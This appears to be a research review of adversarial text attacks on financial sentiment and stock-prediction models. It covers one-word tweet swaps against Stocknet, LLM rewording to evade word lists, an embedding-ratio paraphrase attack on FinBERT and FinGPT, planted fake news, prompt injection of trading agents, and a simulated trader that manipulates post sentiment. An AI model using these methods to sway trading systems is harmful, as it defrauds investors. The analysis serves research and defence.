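# Adversarial text attacks on financial sentiment and stock-prediction models

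## What is an adversarial text attack on a financial model?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to change the model's output by tampering with its input. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a change too faint for people to see can alter the label a model gives an image. Similarly, swapping a word, rephrasing a sentence or adding a line can reverse a text model's output even when both versions mean the same thing to a person.

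Adversarial text attacks are a concern in finance because a good deal of trading now depends on software that processes text. This software collects headlines, social-media posts and company filings and gives each a sentiment score, which is either a label (positive, neutral or negative) or a number that estimates what the text means for investors. Some systems only show the score to a human analyst. Others use it to forecast the share price, and some of these also place the order. Most of the people who write the text don't know the people whose money is at stake, and a few may have something to gain from a wrong score.

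### From headline to order

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a trading system for ten large American companies. Their paper, *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, describes the system in enough detail to follow a single headline through it, such as "Google shares rally after earnings beat."

A language model first matches the headline to a ticker, the short code under which a share trades (here GOOGL). A headline that matches none of the ten companies goes no further. A model then scores the headline between −1 and 1, and in the researchers' illustration the score is +0.84. The system averages all of that day's scores for the company, and then averages the daily figures over seven days to smooth out the noise of any single story. Meanwhile a separate neural network, which receives only the last fifty days of prices and trading volumes, forecasts tomorrow's price. The system combines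 the two signals:

signal = a · (forecast price change) + b · (seven-day sentiment average)

The price change is expressed as a fraction of today's price, and the weights a and b add up to one. If the signal rises above a fixed threshold, the system buys. If the signal falls below the negative of that threshold, the system sells short, which is a bet that the price will drop. In between, it holds cash. It places the order when the market opens the next morning.

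If the Google story is the week's only news about the company, and days without news count as zero, its score of +0.84 raises the seven-day average to 0.12. Flipping the score to −0.84 changes the average to −0.12, a swing of 0.24. If eight other headlines about Google appear on the same day, the same flip moves the average by less than 0.03. Averaging therefore gives some protection, but the least to companies that the press rarely covers. An attacker can also target the step that matches headlines to companies, because a headline the system cannot match contributes nothing to the average.

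Designs differ a great deal in the middle steps. Karaoglu and Gowda (2026), in *Can News Predict the Market?*, discard duplicate stories and articles that never name the company, then weight the rest by age, by how quickly that kind of event tends to move a price, and by how many outlets carried the story. They also tested finished predictions by deleting the supporting articles one by one, most influential first, until the prediction changed. The median prediction changed only at the tenth deletion, but in 20 of 192 cases (10.4%) a single deletion was enough, so those predictions depended on one article even though nobody had tampered with the news.

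### What the models do, and how well

Two tasks in this chain are easy to confuse. In sentiment classification, a model labels a text positive, neutral or negative, and the correct label is the one competent readers agree on. In up-or-down prediction, a model forecasts whether a share price will rise or fall, and the forecast is checked against what the price actually does. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, treat the second task as a function that takes several days of tweets and price data for a company and returns +1 or −1 for the next day. They put the best accuracy on this task at only about 60%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

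The dictionary method, the oldest kind of software for reading financial text, counts words from fixed lists of positive and negative terms. *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, Takala and colleagues, 2013) tested a simple version that labels a sentence neutral if it contains no listed words and negative if at least two-thirds of its listed words are negative. With the word lists that Loughran and McDonald had compiled for financial texts, the method found only 16.2% of the negative sentences, even among sentences whose label no annotator disputed. The method struggles because the tone of financial news often depends on a combination of words. For example, whether "increased" is good or bad depends on whether it describes a profit or a loss.

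Fine-tuned classifiers learn such combinations from examples that people have labelled. In *FinBERT*, Araci (2019) further trained BERT, a general language model of modest size, on financial text. The resulting classifier sorts sentences by sentiment and can return only one of its labels.

With a prompted large language model, an engineer instead describes the task in ordinary language, and the model writes its answer as text. Examples include general chat models and FinGPT, an open family of larger models adapted to financial tasks. The most ambitious version is the trading agent, in which one model receives both the market data and the news and issues the order itself. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built such an agent in 130 lines of code around a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agent outputs an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and two prices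 at which to close the position. It produces no intermediate sentiment score that an engineer could inspect.

A common benchmark for the sentiment task is the Financial PhraseBank, which Malo and colleagues built from about 5,000 sentences of English-language news on companies listed in Helsinki. Sixteen annotators with a background in finance or business, thirteen of them master's students, labelled the sentences, with five to eight people on each. Taking an investor's view, they judged only whether a sentence might push the share price up, down or neither way. By majority vote, 59.4% of the sentences were neutral, 28.2% positive and 12.5% negative.

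On average, two annotators agreed 74.9% of the time. They almost never confused positive with negative (98.7% agreement), but agreement on positive versus neutral dropped to 75.2%, because companies like to describe routine events in glowing terms, which makes it hard to tell good news from promotional language. If an attacker's edit moves a model from positive to negative, something has gone wrong, but if it moves the model from positive to neutral, the sentence may be one on which the annotators would have split anyway.

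In June 2026 Karaoglu and Gowda ran five models on the PhraseBank and then used them in their forecasting pipeline, where the possible answers were a rise, a fall or no clear move. Their RoBERTa is a general language model without financial training, and their Llama and Mistral are small general-purpose models that answer prompts. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | PhraseBank, majority label | PhraseBank, unanimous label | Forecasting price moves |
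|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 61.1 | 67.3 | 37.5 |
| FinBERT | 89.0 | 97.2 | 35.9 |
| FinGPT | 92.0 | 98.7 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 92.1 | 30.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.4 | 92.0 | 35.9 |
| Always answering "neutral" | 59.4 | 61.4 | 48.4 |

FinBERT's score may be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the test sentences in training. According to *Sentiment Analysis of ESG disclosures on Stock Market* (2022), its extra training material included the PhraseBank itself. Araci's own figure for the full set was 86%. For larger chat models, Karaoglu and Gowda collected F1 scores from earlier work. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. On the PhraseBank, the scores range from 0.84 for GPT-4o to 0.96 for the older GPT-4, which suggests that the prompt and the test set-up matter about as much as the model.

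As the last column shows, none of the five models forecast price moves as well as a rule that always answers "neutral". FinGPT is almost perfect at classifying the tone of clean sentences, but its forecasts of what the share does next are wrong more often than right. An attack that flips a sentiment score therefore causes a clear error, whereas one that flips a forecast may replace one poor guess with another.

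### What counts as an adversarial example

Write F(x) for the model's output on a text x, and h(x) for the conclusion that a competent human reader would draw from it. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if

F(x′) ≠ F(x), while h(x′) = h(x).

The second condition matters most, because a model that changes its answer when an edit really changes the text's meaning is working correctly. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, add that the model must have been right about x and that x′ must satisfy whatever constraints the attacker's situation imposes. They discuss constraints on meaning, grammar, how many characters may differ, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which of these apply depends on the setting. For example, a misspelling that would stand out in an annual report can go unnoticed in a tweet.

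Adversarial images nearly always meet the human part of the definition, because the altered picture looks identical to the original. A reworded sentence is visibly different, so someone has to check that it kept its meaning, and researchers have often skipped this check or done it loosely. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits made by two well-known synonym-swapping programs preserved the meaning, and the average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70 on a scale where 4 meant "agree". One program had changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When the researchers enforced meaning and grammar more strictly, that program's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

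Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, repeated the exercise with nine attack programs and 378 participants. The participants gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different label from the official one. They also disagreed with the official label on 11.22% of the untouched texts, so the edits account for perhaps 17 points of the 28.14%. The participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer.

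The first finding matters as much for a trading system as it would elsewhere, but the second matters less, because a clumsy sentence can still affect an automatic order that no human reviews. Both studies used reviews of films and services. Financial prose relies on set phrases and exact figures, so it may well have fewer synonyms that preserve the meaning.

### Why a small push can be enough

A classifier usually produces a probability, which the system compares with a threshold to make a decision. For example, a stock predictor might forecast a rise whenever the probability of one is at least 0.50. An edit that lowers the probability from 0.52 to 0.49 would then change the forecast from "up" to "down", even though the probability has barely changed.

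This push is small when measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), the scale on which most neural classifiers add up evidence before converting it into a probability. A probability of 0.52 corresponds to log-odds of 0.08 and a probability of 0.49 to −0.04, so the push was 0.12. The same push would lower a prediction of 0.90 to about 0.89, which wouldn't change the order. Reversing that prediction would take a push of about 2.2, roughly 18 times as large.

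How easily an attack can flip a model's predictions depends heavily on how close they usually are to the decision threshold. If a stock predictor is right 60% of the time and its probabilities match that record, its average confidence is only 0.60, or about 0.4 in log-odds. A sentiment classifier that is right on 97% of clean sentences will normally be much further from the threshold. Stock predictors should therefore be easier to flip than sentiment classifiers, but this argument is weaker when neural networks are more confident than their accuracy warrants, as they often are.

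Many systems also do nothing when the model's output falls in a middle range. Karaoglu and Gowda, for instance, tuned their thresholds to 0.56 for forecasting a rise and 0.26 for forecasting a fall, and treated everything in between as neutral. In such a system, a small change in the output will more often cancel an order than reverse it.

### What an attacker can change, and what an attacker knows

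Xie and colleagues distinguish manipulation attacks, which edit a text the model was going to receive anyway, from concatenation attacks, which add a new text and leave the existing ones alone. The distinction matters in practice because a company can manipulate its own press release and a dishonest editor can manipulate a headline, but an ordinary social-media user can only add posts, not rewrite other people's. In a concatenation attack, the model still receives the honest original, which can offset the effect of the added text. When Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on the same model, manipulation was clearly stronger. They nevertheless focus on concatenation because it is more realistic, and their main attack adds a new tweet that repeats a genuine one with one word changed.

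The usual terms for how much an attacker knows are those of NIST (2025), the American standards agency. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture and training data, and can calculate how changing each word would affect the output and pick the most damaging change. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit texts and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker is in between and may, for example, know the type of model but not its parameters. Trading firms do not publish their models, so a white-box result describes a worst case, which is how NIST justifies white-box testing.

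An attacker who cannot query the target model can instead develop the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. In finance, the word can also mean that wording that worked on one company's shares works on another's. Studies vary widely in what they assume about the attacker. The attacker in Rizvani and colleagues' work can alter headlines for a day, knows that the system scores headlines, and knows at least one of the shares it trades. Wang and Saxena's attacker has only a public account.

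In all of these cases, the attacker targets a trained model while it is in use, which NIST calls evasion. Corrupting the data a model learns from is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning.

### Counting successes

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the model's output. This definition does not specify which attempts or which output changes count.

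Suppose a stock predictor gets 60 of 100 cases right, and an attack flips 20 of its up-or-down forecasts, 10 that were right and 10 that were wrong. The attack's success rate is 16.7% (10 of 60) if measured over the correct predictions and 20% if measured over all predictions. The predictor still gets 60 cases right, because flipping a wrong forecast makes it right. Accuracy alone would therefore not reveal that the attack had changed a fifth of the forecasts.

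Xie and colleagues count in the first way and attack only cases that the model got right. Wang and Saxena compare the agent's order under attack with the order it gives when nobody interferes, and they count any change in the action or the number of shares, whether or not the original order was sensible. Buying 90 shares instead of 100 counts as a success. This is a fair measure of an outsider's influence over the order, but not of error. The number of tries also matters, because an attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the meaning of "attack success rate" varies so much, between and even within studies, that many comparisons have no sound basis.

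### Rewordings, planted claims and instructions

People in this field use the word "attack" for at least three things, and a system that is safe from one can still be vulnerable to another.

An adversarial example, as defined above, changes the text without changing its meaning. The facts stay the same and a human analyst would reach the same conclusion, but the model's output is wrong. For example, an attacker might reword a sentence so that its sentiment score changes.

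A planted claim is a false statement of fact that somebody puts where a model will read it. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the American stock market lost an estimated $136 billion within minutes. Xie and colleagues mention the event as a warning but do not count it as an adversarial attack. A human who believed the tweet would have sold as well. Even a model that understood every word perfectly would be vulnerable if it did not verify the claim. Wang and Saxena, who call this information injection, point out that trading agents are instructed to treat news as evidence, so an agent that acts on a fake report of a chief executive's arrest is following its instructions. They conclude that no defence can distinguish the fake from a genuine report by examining the content alone. That seems right for a well-made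 fake, so the defender has to check the source of the report and the behaviour of the market instead.

Prompt injection is text meant to give the model new instructions, for example to disregard its trading rules. A human analyst would find such a line in a news feed bizarre and ignore it. Prompt injection can only work on a model that takes instructions in ordinary language, which rules out FinBERT and dictionary methods. Planted claims work on every kind of model and on human readers. Meaning-preserving changes can also affect every kind of model, though against a dictionary method they consist entirely of replacing listed words with unlisted synonyms.

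Some attacks fit more than one category. Rizvani and colleagues tested one that adds a false clause about losses and layoffs to a web headline so that browsers do not display it. Human readers see the original headline, as the definition of an adversarial example requires, but the model also receives the planted claim.

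## How can one changed word in a tweet flip a stock predictor?

In July 2022, Xie and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first study of adversarial attacks in financial language processing. Their lead example is a real tweet about the mining company BHP, which had announced that it would spin off its non-core assets, with the details "expected to be filled in on Tuesday." Given this tweet, the stock predictor Stocknet forecast a rise in the share price. When the researchers added a copy of the tweet with "filled" changed to "exercised", Stocknet forecast a fall.

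The added tweet contains no news about BHP, so something else must explain the reversal. Stocknet may have treated "exercised" as a negative word. Adding any second tweet might have had the same effect. Or the forecast may have been so close to even that almost any change could have reversed it. The paper's experiments only partly distinguish between these explanations.

### The data and the three models

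Four years earlier, Xu and Cohen (2018) had published both Stocknet and the data in *Stock Movement Prediction from Tweets and Historical Prices*. They chose 88 heavily traded stocks: all eight conglomerates and the ten largest companies in each of eight other industries. They collected each stock's daily prices and the tweets containing its ticker symbol for January 2014 to January 2016. Each case in the data is one stock on one trading day.

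Xu and Cohen removed the 38.72% of cases in which the price change was between -0.5% and 0.55%. This left rises and falls almost equally common, but it also makes the task easier than real forecasting, because nobody knows in advance which days will have such small changes.

The version Xie and colleagues used has 57,533 tweets and 10,824 cases, with 9,416 for training and 1,408 for testing. The tweets average about 1.3 per company per trading day. Popular companies surely had many more, but for many others a single added tweet must have been a large part of the day's text.

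Stocknet receives five days of tweets and prices. It turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers), combines the words of each tweet into one vector, and summarizes each day as a weighted average of its tweet vectors. During training, it learns which kinds of tweet to weight more heavily. The weights always add up to one, so a new tweet on any subject takes some weight away from the others. The rest of the network combines the daily summaries with the prices and produces one probability for a rise and one for a fall.

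The other two victim models, FinGRU and FinLSTM, process tweets the same way Stocknet does but handle the sequence of days with standard recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM respectively. They are otherwise identical to each other. Xie and colleagues trained each model for 100 rounds and kept the version that did best on the test cases, so some of its correct answers on those cases will have been lucky.

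None of these models forecasts well. In Xu and Cohen's own test, Stocknet was right 58.23% of the time. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect forecasts, was 0.08. A version given only tweets was equally accurate, with a coefficient of 0.07, while a version given only prices was right 54.96% of the time, with a coefficient of 0.02. Nearly all of Stocknet's modest skill comes from the tweets, the only input that Xie and colleagues let the attacker change.

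### Searching for the tweet and the word

The attack involves three choices: which tweet to copy, which word in it to change, and which near-synonym to put in its place. Xie and colleagues write the altered text as

c′ = (1 − m·z)·c + m·z·u·S(c)

Here c stands for the words in the company's tweets on the day of the attack, and c′ for the same tweets after the changes. The list m has a 1 for each tweet the attack copies and a 0 for each of the others. The list z has a 1 for each word the attack changes and a 0 for each of the others. S(c) contains a set of candidate replacements for each word, and u selects one from each set.

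When the attack changes a word, m·z is 1, so the formula replaces the original word with the selected candidate. For every other word, m·z is 0, which removes the second term and leaves the original word in place. Two budgets limit the attack to at most b_s tweets and at most b_w words in each. Both budgets are one in the main experiment.

The altered copy then joins the genuine tweets, as a quote tweet would on Twitter, and the attacker looks for the choices that do the most damage:

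minimise L( f(c′ ∪ C, P) ) over m, z and u

C is the set of genuine tweets from the last few days, P is the price data, and f is the victim model. The symbol ∪ means that the attack adds c′ to C and removes nothing. L is the attack loss, which decreases as the forecast moves away from the correct answer. The attacker can add tweets only on the current day because tweets can't be backdated.

Suppose a company has five tweets today, each fifteen words long, and every word has ten candidate replacements. If an attacker can change only one word in one tweet, there are 750 possible versions, few enough for a computer to try them all. Allowing two changed words in each of two tweets raises the number to about 1.1 billion. The attacker also can't guide the search by changing a word slightly and checking whether the forecast gets worse, because each word is either replaced or left alone.

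For this reason, Xie and colleagues let the entries of m and z take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. Instead of a single replacement word, the model receives a weighted blend of the candidates' vectors. The loss now changes smoothly, so the attacker can calculate its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each choice becomes slightly stronger or weaker. The search follows the gradient to lower the loss, then converts the fractions back into definite choices by keeping the options with the highest values. This last step can weaken the attack, because the most damaging blend may not resemble any single word.

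The researchers tried two versions of the search. The joint solver adjusts the tweet, the word and the replacement at once. The alternating greedy solver switches between two steps. It tries out tweets and words to find those that increase the model's error most, and it uses the blending method only to pick the replacement. The joint solver stopped improving after about four rounds of adjustment.

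Both solvers need the victim model's gradients, so the attack is white-box. In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, an article about the study, co-author Dakuo Wang claims that a manipulator does not "need access to an investor's model or data." The experiments do not support this, because the researchers always attacked the model whose gradients they had used. Their paper mentions black-box attacks only as a problem for future defences.

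### How often the forecasts flipped

The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts that each attack reversed by adding one tweet with one changed word. The random attack makes its choices without optimisation. The deletion attacks add a copy of a tweet with one word missing.

| Model | Swap, random | Swap, joint | Swap, greedy | Deletion, random | Deletion, joint | Deletion, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
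| Stocknet | 4.5 | 16.8 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| FinGRU | 5.1 | 16.4 | 14.1 | 4.0 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| FinLSTM | 11.9 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 11.6 |

If Stocknet was right on about 58% of the 1,408 test cases, the researchers had roughly 820 correct forecasts to attack. The joint solver would then have reversed about 138 of them, compared with 37 for the random attack, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The joint solver did better than the greedy solver on Stocknet and FinGRU but worse on FinLSTM. Swapping a word worked better than deleting one, by 4 to 5 percentage points on average.

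A real attacker could not tell which forecasts were correct without knowing the next day's price. If the same attack also reversed 16.8% of the wrong forecasts, Stocknet's overall accuracy would drop only from 58% to about 55%. That is a smaller effect than one would expect from the success rate, but it may still be costly. In the paper's trading simulation, the attack took a further $3,200 from a $10,000 portfolio.

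Xie and colleagues also allowed the attack to use more tweets and change more words. The success rate rose slightly and then levelled off, so they consider one tweet with one changed word the most efficient attack.

### Is it the word or the extra tweet?

The random attack is a control that separates the effect of a well-chosen word from the effect of adding any altered tweet. For Stocknet and FinGRU, the optimised swap reversed more than three times as many forecasts as the random one, so the choice of tweet and word mattered.

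FinLSTM is different, because a random swap reversed 11.9% of its forecasts, nearly three-quarters of what the joint solver achieved. A random deletion also reversed 11.9%, about the same as the optimised deletions (12.1% and 11.6%). Since choosing the deleted word carefully made little difference, these reversals probably came from the added tweet itself, which shifts the weighted average of the day's text, rather than from the missing word. Optimisation did help when the attack swapped a word, raising the share of reversed forecasts by 4.6 points with the joint solver and 7.8 with the greedy one.

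FinLSTM is much more sensitive to a random tweet than FinGRU, which is odd because the two models are so similar. One possible reason is that FinLSTM's forecasts happened to end up closer to the threshold. The table covers a single trained copy of each model, and another copy of FinLSTM, trained from a different random starting point, might have behaved more like FinGRU. The differences between the three models are therefore weak evidence of which design is safest.

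Xie and colleagues do not report what happens when the added tweet is an exact copy of the original, which is the most important missing control. People often retweet financial news unchanged, so if an exact copy reversed 10% of FinLSTM's forecasts, the model would have a serious problem even without an adversary.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), a later study of language-model forecasters, included a control of this kind. The researchers put a fabricated news article into the models' input and, in a separate test, put a genuine article in the same position. The genuine article changed the forecast about a third as often, so they could attribute most of the effect to the fabricated claim rather than to having an extra article in the input.

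For Stocknet, the manipulation attack provides part of the missing evidence. It keeps the number of tweets the same, so any reversal must come from the changed word. Manipulation reversed more forecasts than concatenation did with the same budgets of one tweet and one word, so a single changed word can reverse a Stocknet forecast without an extra tweet.

Xie and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two attacks that success at one does not carry over to the other, and that researchers should treat them as separate tasks. Dilution seems a simpler explanation for the gap. If a company has only one tweet on a given day and the attacker replaces it, the day's summary moves all the way from the original text to the altered one. If the attacker adds the altered tweet instead, and the model weights the two equally, the summary moves only half as far.

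### Does the altered tweet still mean the same?

An adversarial example has to leave a competent reader's conclusion unchanged. Xie and colleagues tried to ensure this by taking replacements only from the words closest to the original in GloVe, a widely used collection of word vectors, but they report no human ratings of the altered tweets.

GloVe assigns similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, and these words are often not synonyms. Opposites such as "rise" and "fall" appear in much the same sentences. "Filled" and "exercised" may have similar vectors because brokers fill orders and investors exercise options, but it makes no sense to say that details are "expected to be exercised in on Tuesday." The method also compares only the two words, without checking whether the replacement fits the sentence.

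The paper lists ten successful examples, all of which changed a forecast from a rise to a fall. About half are in broken English. "Mover and Shakers" became "Shoulder and Shakers", stocks "you might want to buy" became stocks "you might confirm to buy", and "unlikely at moment" became "unlikely at playday". A reader would still understand most of these tweets but would probably think something had gone wrong with them.

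One example fails the definition because it changes the tweet's meaning. "Top Buy Stocks for July 29" became "Top unsettled Stocks for July 29", which removes the recommendation to buy. A model that becomes less optimistic after this change is arguably working correctly. The University of Illinois's own report on the study, *Research shows modified retweets could fool stock trader algorithms* (Laws, 2022), describes "exercised" and "unsettled" as "negative terms", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the meaning stays the same.

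Other examples meet the definition only because the original tweets had little meaning to preserve. Several are spam that lists four or five ticker symbols after a phrase such as "Latest information on #stocks like". A reader learns nothing about the stocks whether the tweet says "information" or "discovery". These cases show that text with no investment content can determine a forecast, but they don't show the model misinterpreting news that a human would have understood.

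The researchers used a word-counting program to compare the vocabulary of the tweets, the words their solvers had chosen, the Financial PhraseBank and 15 general collections of English text. The solvers' words were closer to financial writing than randomly chosen words were. This shows that the attack stays within the vocabulary of the subject, but it doesn't show whether a given sentence kept its meaning.

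IBM Research quotes another co-author, Pin-Yu Chen, as saying that the human eye is unlikely to notice the change. That may well be true for a busy person scrolling through a feed, but an unnoticed change can still alter a tweet's meaning, and nobody has tested these tweets for either. Stricter checks like those Morris and colleagues used would reject a good part of the ten published examples, so the true rate for meaning-preserving changes is probably well below 16.8%.

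### Misreading, or forecasts near the threshold?

A success rate alone does not measure how much the altered tweets changed the model's output or how far that output was from the threshold.

Suppose that the log-odds of Stocknet's correct forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 0.65, or probabilities between 0.50 and 0.66. This would fit a well-calibrated model that is right 58% of the time. Lowering the log-odds by 0.11 is then enough to reverse 16.8% of these forecasts, all of them with a probability below 0.53. If Stocknet is instead overconfident, with log-odds spread evenly between 0 and 3, or probabilities of up to 0.95, reversing the same share requires lowering the log-odds by about 0.50. A change of that size can reverse forecasts with a probability of up to 0.62.

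If the changed word shifted the model's probability by only 0.11, the model hardly reacted, and the reversals mostly reflect how uncertain its original forecasts were. If the shift was 0.50, an irrelevant word substantially influenced its estimate. Xie and colleagues do not report the probabilities behind the forecasts, so their results are compatible with either case.

The low accuracy of stock predictors suggests that many forecasts fall near the threshold. *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) provides some indirect support. The study used the same 88 stocks but only price data. Its network calculates a single number for each case and forecasts a rise if it is positive and a fall if it is negative, so the distance from zero measures the model's confidence. With ordinary training, the error on the training cases kept falling while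 the error on new cases fluctuated around its starting level, so the patterns the network had learned mostly did not carry over.

They nudged the network's internal summary of each case in whichever direction would hurt the forecast most, and trained the network to give the right answer anyway. This moves the training cases further from zero, the decision threshold. On average over two data sets, the resulting model was 3.11% more accurate, in relative terms, than the best earlier method. Because protecting the model against small nudges also made it more accurate, ordinary training probably leaves too many cases close to the threshold. The nudges stood in for random variation in prices, though, so the study does not show how the same models would react to a changed word.

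The choice of word also matters, at least for Stocknet and FinGRU. The optimised attack reversed more than three times as many forecasts as the random control, although both started from the same forecasts, at the same distances from the threshold. The difference must come from how far and in which direction the chosen words moved the forecasts. A forecast near the threshold is easy to reverse, but the model still has to respond to the new word in the wrong way.

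Such responses could come from accidental patterns in the training data. The models learned from 9,416 cases in which the tweets were weak predictors of the next day's price. In data like these, some harmless words will have appeared more often before a fall than before a rise just by chance. A model trained on them will treat those words as bad news, and the solvers are good at finding them. If this explanation is right, "misreading" is a slightly generous term for what happened to the BHP tweet, because it implies that Stocknet understood the original, when it may have attached as little real meaning to "filled" as it did to "exercised".

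FinLSTM's forecasts seem to have flipped mainly because they were close to the threshold, since many changed when a random tweet was added. But the results don't rule out that this model is more sensitive to the number of tweets.

The effect of larger budgets does not settle the matter either. The success rate levelled off, though it should have kept rising if most forecasts were close to the threshold and every additional tweet gave an equal push. The remaining forecasts may have been much further from the threshold, or each additional tweet may have added less than the one before. The second explanation is likely, because the solver picks the most damaging changes first and all of the day's tweets share a fixed total weight.

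Measuring the success rate at each level of the model's confidence, and the success rate of an exact copy, would help a great deal. Both measurements would take little work because Xie and colleagues have published their code, data and trained victim models. These include a fourth model, HAN, which does not appear in the paper's results. HAN was right 57.64% of the time in Xu and Cohen's comparison. But no independent team appears to have published a replication, so the success rates come from one set of experiments with one data set.

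### Later attacks

Later researchers have mostly attacked other targets. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% success rate for a method called ChameleonAttack. The method first searches for damaging words using a continuous relaxation, as Xie and colleagues did, and then rewrites the result as fluent text. The rewriting addresses the most obvious weakness of the tweets above. Despite the paper's title, its main result concerns FinBERT and the Financial PhraseBank, so the attack changes a sentence's sentiment label, not a share price forecast.

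The figure of 93.4% does not by itself refute the idea that stock predictors should be easier to flip than sentiment classifiers, which are usually more confident, because the two attacks worked under very different limits. FinBERT receives only a sentence from the PhraseBank, so an attacker who rewrites that sentence controls the whole input. Xie and colleagues could add one tweet to several days of genuine tweets and prices, and change only one word in it. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same share of the input and the same number of changes, and would check the altered texts with human readers.

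Other recent work on social media and trading does not require the meaning to stay the same. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, simulated a market in which one trader learns by trial and error and can instruct a large language model to write posts that other traders follow. The trader learned to increase its profits by manipulating the sentiment of its posts. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) goes further and generates false financial information to test trading agents. Its justification is that earlier work concentrated on exposing weaknesses in models and did not trace misinformation from the text to the trading decision.

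## Can rewording a sentence change its sentiment score but not its meaning?

Dictionary-based sentiment models are the easiest to fool because they score only the words on their lists. They are also still common. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues, 2026) reports that most indicators of news sentiment count words, and so only partly capture context and negation.

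One common formula for the tone of a text is

tone = (P − N) / (P + N)

Here P is the number of words in the text that are on the positive list, and N is the number on the negative list. The result lies between −1 and +1. Suppose the negative list includes "weak" and "decline", the positive list includes "improved", and a company writes: "Weak demand led to a decline in sales, although margins improved." With one positive and two negative words, the tone is −0.33. Changing "weak" to "soft" leaves one negative word and raises the tone to 0. If the company also changes "a decline in sales" to "lower sales", no negative word remains and the tone is +1. An investor would learn the same thing from all three versions.

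A single synonym can determine a headline's sentiment score, because a headline rarely contains more than one or two words from the sentiment list. Two substitutions would barely change the score of an annual report, which may contain hundreds of those words.

### Writing around the word list

A large language model can do this rewording automatically, and companies already adapt their disclosures to the software that reads them. In *Sentiment Spin*, Leippold (2023) used GPT-3 to rewrite sentences from the Financial PhraseBank to get past keyword scoring. The working-paper version reports a success rate of close to 99% for the negative sentences.

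This was an easy target. In Malo and colleagues' test, a simple dictionary method found only 16.2% of the negative sentences, even though none had been reworded to fool it. The PhraseBank has about 600 negative sentences. If Leippold's dictionary did no better and he counted only the sentences it had scored correctly, the 99% figure covers roughly 100 sentences, many of which probably contained just one or two listed words. The attacker also needs no special access, since the best-known financial word lists are public.

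Leippold reported that context-aware models such as BERT "remain robust" against the same rewrites. But GPT-3 had produced those rewrites to avoid words on a list, which FinBERT doesn't use, and nothing in the procedure steered GPT-3 towards wording that FinBERT handles badly. The experiment therefore showed that an attack built for dictionaries does not transfer well to BERT-type models, but it didn't show how those models would cope with an attack built for them. Leippold tested this the following year and found that they coped much less well.

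### Searching for a paraphrase that FinBERT gets wrong

In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Can Türetken (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to attack FinBERT and FinGPT. The work is closely related to Can Türetken's University of Zurich master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (2024), which Leippold examined.

The attack relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text internally. Two texts that a model treats as alike have similar embeddings. GPT-4o first writes a set of paraphrases, 25 per sentence according to a newsletter review of the 2026 journal version, tommijohnsen's *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*. The attack then ranks each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x by the ratio

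R(x′) = (similarity of x and x′ under GPT-4o) / (similarity of x and x′ under the victim model)

Suppose GPT-4o gives two paraphrases the same similarity to the original, 0.95, while FinBERT gives the first 0.90 and the second 0.60. The ratios of GPT-4o's score to FinBERT's are then 1.06 and 1.58. The attacker prefers the second paraphrase because GPT-4o, the stronger model, scores it as nearly the same as the original, while FinBERT represents it quite differently. Before the attacker tries one of the top three candidates on the victim model, GPT-4o checks that the candidate's sentiment matches the original's.

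The ratio contains no sentiment label, so the attacker does not need to know the correct label in advance. The attacker looks for a large shift in the victim model's representation and hopes that the predicted label changes with it.

Leippold and Can Türetken call the attack white-box, whereas tommijohnsen calls it black-box because it uses no gradients. White-box fits better because the attacker needs the victim model's embeddings. These are easy to get for FinBERT and FinGPT, which anyone can download, but would be much harder to get for a private model inside a trading firm.

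### How many labels changed, and in which direction

The researchers attacked both models on the PhraseBank, Twitter Financial News Sentiment (a set of financial tweets), and SEntFiN (a collection of financial news annotated for sentiment). In their abstract, they say only that the attack changed "a substantial proportion" of the predictions, but the review gives the percentages.

| Data | FinBERT labels changed | FinGPT labels changed |
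|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | low forties |
| SEntFiN | 50% | low forties |

The review also reports that accuracy on the PhraseBank fell from 97.2% to 71.0% for FinBERT and from 99.2% to 78.5% for FinGPT. Neither the paper's abstract nor the thesis's gives an accuracy, so these four numbers are second-hand. A second newsletter, klementoninvesting's *tripping up sentiment indicators*, gives rounder figures for the same research, with about 40% of assessments flipped and accuracy down about 20%.

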